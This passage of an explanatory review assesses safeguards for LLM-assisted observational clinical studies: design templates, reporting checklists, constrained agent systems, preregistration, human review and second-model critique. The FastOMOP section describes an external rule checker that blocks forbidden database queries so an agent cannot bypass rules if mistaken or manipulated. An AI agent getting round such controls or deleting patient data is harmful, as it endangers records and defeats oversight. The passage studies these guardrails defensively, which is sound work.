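Wang and colleagues tested whether people could use the HARPER template. Five groups from their own task force each filled it in for one study. Four of the studies were already published and one was still being planned. The task force then clarified some of the template's labels and instructions. The exercise did not test whether HARPER leads to better designs, and the users were experts.

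There is also no direct evidence that filling in the template with a model's help improves a design. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* took its nine questions from HARPER, so its results suggest that a large model can fill in much of the template plausibly. It did not compare designs made with and without the template. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a test in which GPT-4 wrote sections of trial protocols and scored above 80% on relevance and terminology but 40% or less on clinical logic and on references. The lower scores rose to about 80% when the system first retrieved regulators' guidance and records of other trials. Giving a model HARPER's instructions and worked examples might help in the same way.

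A template is useful partly because filling it in takes thought. A model can complete every table in a minute, and the result may look as careful as an expert's. The physician should probably write at least the reasons without help.

TARGET is a 21-item checklist for reporting target trial emulations. Its developers describe it in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025). Authors have to specify each part of the trial they wanted to imitate and the analysis plan, and show how they matched these to their data. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, they should also state the assumptions behind a causal reading of the result. The checklist addresses a common omission, since 38% of the 47 trial emulations in *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* did not specify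 the protocol of the trial they were imitating. *PLOS Medicine* now asks that new emulation studies follow TARGET, as Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference*.

The developers hope that TARGET will also improve how researchers conduct studies, but that was not its purpose. Hansford and colleagues warn against using it to judge a study's quality or risk of bias. A paper could satisfy all 21 items and still have immortal time bias. TARGET is also written for studies that adjust only for confounders measured at the start. The steroid study must account for oxygen levels that change after admission, so the checklist doesn't fully cover it.

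The method behind the checklist has better support. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* attributes many past disagreements between observational studies and trials to avoidable design flaws, and the re-analyses of hormone therapy and ovarian cancer chemotherapy are examples.

### Systems that limit what an agent can do

*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Mayo Clinic uses to turn a study protocol into a set of patients and an analysis. The system targets mistakes in using local data, such as assuming that a patient received a drug because a doctor ordered it. It gives the model written procedures for such problems only at the stage where they apply. Once the user accepts a decision, such as the choice of time zero, later stages must keep to it.

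The main test used GPT-5.1, 24 study tasks and four synthetic databases, with two runs of each combination. In each run, the agent received the study's requirements, wrote its code, received a change to one requirement and revised the code. It had to deliver five products:

- a list of patients with their treatment group and starting date;
- a record of which eligibility conditions each patient met;
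- each patient's final eligibility;
- the number of patients who met each condition;
- the number remaining after each exclusion.

A run passed only if all five matched the reference answers.

| What the agent received | Passed, three complex databases | Passed, simple database |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, supplied stage by stage | 137 of 144 (95.1%) | 44 of 48 |
| The same procedures, through a search tool | 87 of 144 (60.4%) | 45 of 48 |
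| Descriptions of the data, without procedures | 0 of 144 | 13 of 48 |
| Only the structure of the database | 0 of 144 | 33 of 48 |

Giving the agent the procedures in stages helped only in the complex databases, where it had to choose between several plausible sources or dates, or search more than a thousand tables. Given the zeros, a clinician would be taking a risk by relying on an agent that has only a hospital's data dictionary.

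Corrections also caused new errors. After one requirement was changed, 19 failed runs across all four databases became correct and 11 correct runs became wrong. A physician who corrects an agent should therefore check the whole result again.

Li and colleagues also adapted two other systems to the largest database. EmulatRx, the system from Weill Cornell, produced code that ran in 23 of 48 attempts but never delivered a fully correct set of products. HealthFlow's code ran in 41 of 48 attempts and was fully correct once. In 23 of those attempts it found no patients, although there were patients to find. Both systems were built for other tasks and might do better on those, but the results show that code that runs is little evidence of a correct analysis.

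Performance was much lower on 13 real requests from Mayo Clinic. The system found 60.7% of the data tables that appeared in analysts' own code, compared with 26.6% without the procedures. Some of the gap arose because the analysts had revised their code as physicians changed their requests. Five analysts who used the system estimated that a typical study would take a median of 28 hours of active work instead of 40. That estimate assumes that physicians answer every question immediately, and 28 hours is still more than three working days for an expert.

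The benchmark takes the protocol as correct. If the protocol built in immortal time, a run that passed would reproduce it exactly.

Kim and colleagues give the model even less freedom. In their system, THESEUS, a model turns a written study description into a form covering the study period, follow-up window, adjustment for confounding and outcome model. The user accepts or rejects each change, and fixed rules then write the code. This should prevent coding errors in which an agent adds a variable that the plan excluded.

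A test in June 2026 gave eight models descriptions from 30 published studies. For the 15 studies that did not use the data network THESEUS was built for, the models got the follow-up window right in 8 to 14 cases, and most models got this part of the form wrong more often than any other. Immortal time often results from how that window is defined. The test covered only the models' answers, so it can't show how many errors a user would catch before accepting an answer.

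*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) targets claims that go beyond the analysis. The system includes a claim in the final report only if it can link the claim to a result, the code, the study specification, the data or a recorded assumption. It removes other claims or rewrites them as limitations. Its rules also block causal wording when the analysis is only descriptive.

The benchmark had 36 tasks, based on 12 questions each posed at three levels of detail, and used the records of 1,295 liver cancer patients from one hospital. It scored the study specification, code, charts and report.

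| System | Code ran | Claims traced to evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCARE | 92% | 90% | 6% |
| ProCARE without the claim check | 92% | Not scored | 26% |
| Codex | 89% | 69% | 14% |
| Claude Code | 86% | 66% | 16% |

The fall in unsupported claims from 26% to 6% is the best evidence that the claim check works. It is less clear why ProCARE without the check made more unsupported claims than the two general coding agents. ProCARE's developers wrote the scoring rules, though a panel of five experts broadly agreed with the automatic scores for the specifications, code, charts and writing. ProCARE did worse on NHANES data, where its code ran in 58% of tasks and 9% of its claims were unsupported.

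Fan and colleagues write that a successful run does not establish causal validity or adequate control of confounding. In the immortal time example, the claim that treated patients died at a rate of 12.9 per 100 person-years would pass, because the results contain that number. The system might block the claim that the drug prevents deaths, but that claim might pass too if the specification recorded the assumption that follow-up was correctly timed.

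In *FastOMOP*, Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues (2026) separate the model from the rules that govern it. The agent can't query the database directly. A separate program checks each query against fixed rules and refuses forbidden ones, so the model can't bypass the rules even if it makes a mistake or is manipulated. The system also logs every step.

They tested it on 2,047 questions generated from templates, such as how many patients were taking a particular blood thinner. The agent's query returned the correct result for 84% of questions on MIMIC-IV, 87% on records from an English hospital trust and 94% on a synthetic dataset of only 27 patients. Accuracy fell to 40% for questions with three or more medical concepts. The steroid study's eligibility criteria could easily involve that many, including COVID-19, oxygen levels, earlier steroid use and several chronic diseases.

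FastOMOP blocked all 20 harmful requests, such as one to delete a table of patients. This is encouraging, but a system that let through 14% of harmful requests would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 20 (0.86²⁰).

Moeller-Grell and colleagues go too far in concluding that reliability depends on the system's architecture and not on the model's capability. They did not test the same agents without the separate rules, and 16% of the answers on MIMIC-IV were wrong even with those rules. The rules protect the data from damage and unauthorised access, but they would allow a query that counts follow-up from the wrong date, because it only reads permitted data. An agent for study design is planned but has not yet been built.

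### Registering the plan

Preregistration means putting a dated study plan on public record before seeing the results. It is meant to stop researchers from searching for an analysis that gives a favourable result. *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals* gives an example of how many analyses they can choose from. Researchers analysed the link between red meat and mortality in NHANES in 1,208 ways, and got a hazard ratio above 1 in 435 of them and below 1 in the other 773.

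*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when another run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can try many versions and readers will never know. This is in reply to the objection that registration is pointless when runs are so cheap and quick. The paper is about experiments on AI agents, but the argument applies equally to an agent that analyses patient records.

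The best test comes from randomised trials in economics. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics for signs that researchers had adjusted their analyses to reach statistical significance. Many registrations were too vague to restrict what researchers did after collecting the data. The working paper reports no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies overall, but significantly fewer signs of manipulation in studies registered with a complete analysis plan. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. Still, a clinician who registers only a title and an outcome shouldn't expect much protection against this kind of manipulation.

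Registration is harder to enforce in observational research because the data already exist. *Transparency in the secondary use of health data* points out that researchers usually have to inspect routine data before they can write a sensible plan, and that what they see can bias the plan. To limit this bias, Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers begin by counting outcomes without splitting patients by treatment, which shows whether the study is feasible without revealing which treatment looks better.

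Someone also has to compare the paper with the registered plan. *Discrepancy review* describes a procedure in which a reviewer completes the same 18-point survey for the registration and the manuscript, then reports any differences. This takes time from someone who understands study design. A registered plan can also contain the wrong time zero, and following the plan will not fix that mistake.

Researchers who use a language model to label data can keep changing the prompt or the model until they get the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that they fix the procedure, register it, and run the final analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the paper's tests, this reduced manipulation, but at least one manipulative set-up still worked on four of the six later models.

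### Checks by people

A statistician or epidemiologist who reviews the plan before anyone gets access to the data can catch a wrong time zero, a missing confounder or a question that the data can't answer. The design is still easy to change at that point, and nobody knows yet which design would give the most pleasing result. The case for this review is strong, but the evidence is indirect, such as the finding that tuberculosis papers with authors in epidemiology departments confused prediction with causation less often.

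Human reviewers also miss many errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into manuscripts about randomised trials. Peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. A specialist who reads a short protocol and can question the physician may do better than a peer reviewer with a finished manuscript, but the experiment did not test this.

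Line-by-line code review is meant to catch differences between the plan and what the agent did. The eye study shows why this review is needed, but not how many errors a reviewer would find or how long the review would take. Mayo Clinic's estimate of 28 hours covers an analyst's work on the whole study, so it is only a rough guide to the time needed for review.

A log of prompts, model versions, code and discarded analyses makes a hidden search easier to detect. Miao and colleagues used agents' logs to trace how a stated belief changed the analysis. Their reviewers could not see this from the summaries. A log takes almost no effort to keep, but it helps only if someone reads it, and there is little evidence on whether keeping one makes researchers more careful.

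Repeating a run is also easy. It can reveal unstable answers but misses errors that the model makes every time, as in the eye study. Changing something that should make no difference, such as the order of two designs in the prompt, may help more.

### Asking a second model

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a flawed design. It contains 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair comes from a published paper, and the other is nearly identical but has a serious flaw added. Each model judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the sounder design both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

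Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders only 43% of the time, so its choice often depended on which design came first. These scores may understate what the models can do, because Ebadian and colleagues removed the easiest pairs and estimate that only 86% of the rest are valid. On the other hand, the models were asked to choose between two designs, whereas a physician with a single protocol doesn't know whether it has a flaw.

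The models sometimes favored the flawed design because it was more specific or followed common practice. This is worrying for clinical research, where timing problems are so common that a model that favors conventional designs could easily approve one with immortal time bias.

Models asked for criticism may also object to valid work. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims one at a time, and the models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. A model's objection is therefore not evidence of a flaw, so its review should be judged by whether it identifies the right problem. In a public-health example with an implausibly high correlation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the right problem 96% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 20% of the time.

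The models did worse when they had to combine several sources into one estimate. They gave a source with impossible statistics nearly as much weight as one with valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact checks to make. They measured each source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model ignored the source and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. For Opus 4.5, the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.39 and of valid ones by 0.18. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.04.

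Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh for these two models, since they discounted the impossible figures more. But some of the other models trusted both kinds of statistics more after receiving the checklist. A physician should probably ask a second model to review the protocol on its own, quote the exact line that causes each problem, and explain how the problem would change the result.

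Second-model review works best on narrow tasks with fixed rules. In *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 to check simple tests that compare proportions in medical papers. They refined the prompt over dozens of rounds on 20 papers, then tested it on 20 others. The model correctly assessed the choice of test in 147 of 148 cases and the reported test statistic in 92 of 97.

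The model saved no time, however. It took 407 seconds and a human reviewer took 374, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also sometimes copied the authors' figures without checking them, and gave different output when run again. During development, it could not reliably decide whether a different kind of test would suit the data better, so Dong and colleagues left that decision to people. Choosing time zero requires much more of this kind of judgement.

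*Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) is closer to study design because GPT-4o reviewed statistical analysis plans for trials of 15 drugs and public-health interventions. But ChatGPT and Grok graded those reviews, and they may miss the same problems that GPT-4o does.

### A plan for the steroid study

The physician with several thousand COVID-19 records can combine these safeguards. The study would compare the two policies from the earlier trial emulation: six days of steroids once a patient becomes severely short of oxygen, or no steroids. Follow-up can start at admission because every patient follows both policies until the policies require different treatment.

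The physician doesn't need to be able to read the agent's code to check whether it meets this requirement. They can invent a few patients, work out the right answers by hand and compare them with the code's output.

| Invented patient | Follows the steroid policy | Follows the no-steroid policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on day 2, never short of oxygen, no steroids | Yes | Yes |
| Short of oxygen on day 3, starts six days of steroids that day | Yes | Only until day 3 |
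| Short of oxygen on day 3, never gets steroids | Only until day 3 | Yes |

Code that groups patients by whether they ever received steroids would put the first patient only in the untreated group. This error made the useless drug look beneficial. Li and colleagues similarly used invented cases to make sure their benchmark could distinguish correct code from plausible mistakes.

In the plan below, "tested" means researchers have measured the safeguard's effect on some relevant kind of error, though often outside clinical research. They have not tested the plan as a whole.

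| Step | Error it targets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill in HARPER, using a model for suggestions and writing the reasons without it | Missing or conflicting design decisions | Untested, except for ease of use |
| 2. Describe the study neutrally, without mentioning the hoped-for result | Advice that suits the user | Tested on surveys and simulated data |
| 3. Ask a second model to quote and explain specific flaws in the protocol | Flaws that the first model missed | Tested on machine-learning designs and statistical claims |
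| 4. Have a statistician or epidemiologist review the protocol before data access | Wrong time zero, missing confounders, unanswerable questions | Untested |
| 5. Register the complete analysis plan | Searching for a favourable result | Tested in economics trials, without random assignment |
| 6. Use an agent with staged local procedures to select the patients | Wrong data sources and inconsistent dates | Tested, mostly on synthetic databases |
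| 7. Run the invented patients, and count real patients after each exclusion | Code that departs from the plan | Untested |
| 8. Have an analyst read the code for eligibility, time zero, treatment and adjustment | Silent errors | Untested |
| 9. Repeat the run, and investigate any disagreement | Unstable output | Tested; misses errors that recur in every run |
| 10. Keep a log of every prompt, model version and analysis | Undisclosed searching | Untested as a way to prevent errors |
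| 11. Trace each claim in the paper to a result | Unsupported claims | Tested on liver cancer records and public health data |
| 12. Complete the TARGET checklist, and add how the analysis handled changing oxygen levels | Unclear reporting | Untested as a way to improve designs |

Steps 4 and 8 need the most expert time. If the physician can get only an afternoon of a statistician's help, it should go to step 4, because the agent in step 6 will follow the protocol even if it is flawed, and the later checks compare the work with that same protocol. The physician can use the invented patients to catch some coding errors without help, but would already have to know about immortal time to invent a patient whose data would reveal it.
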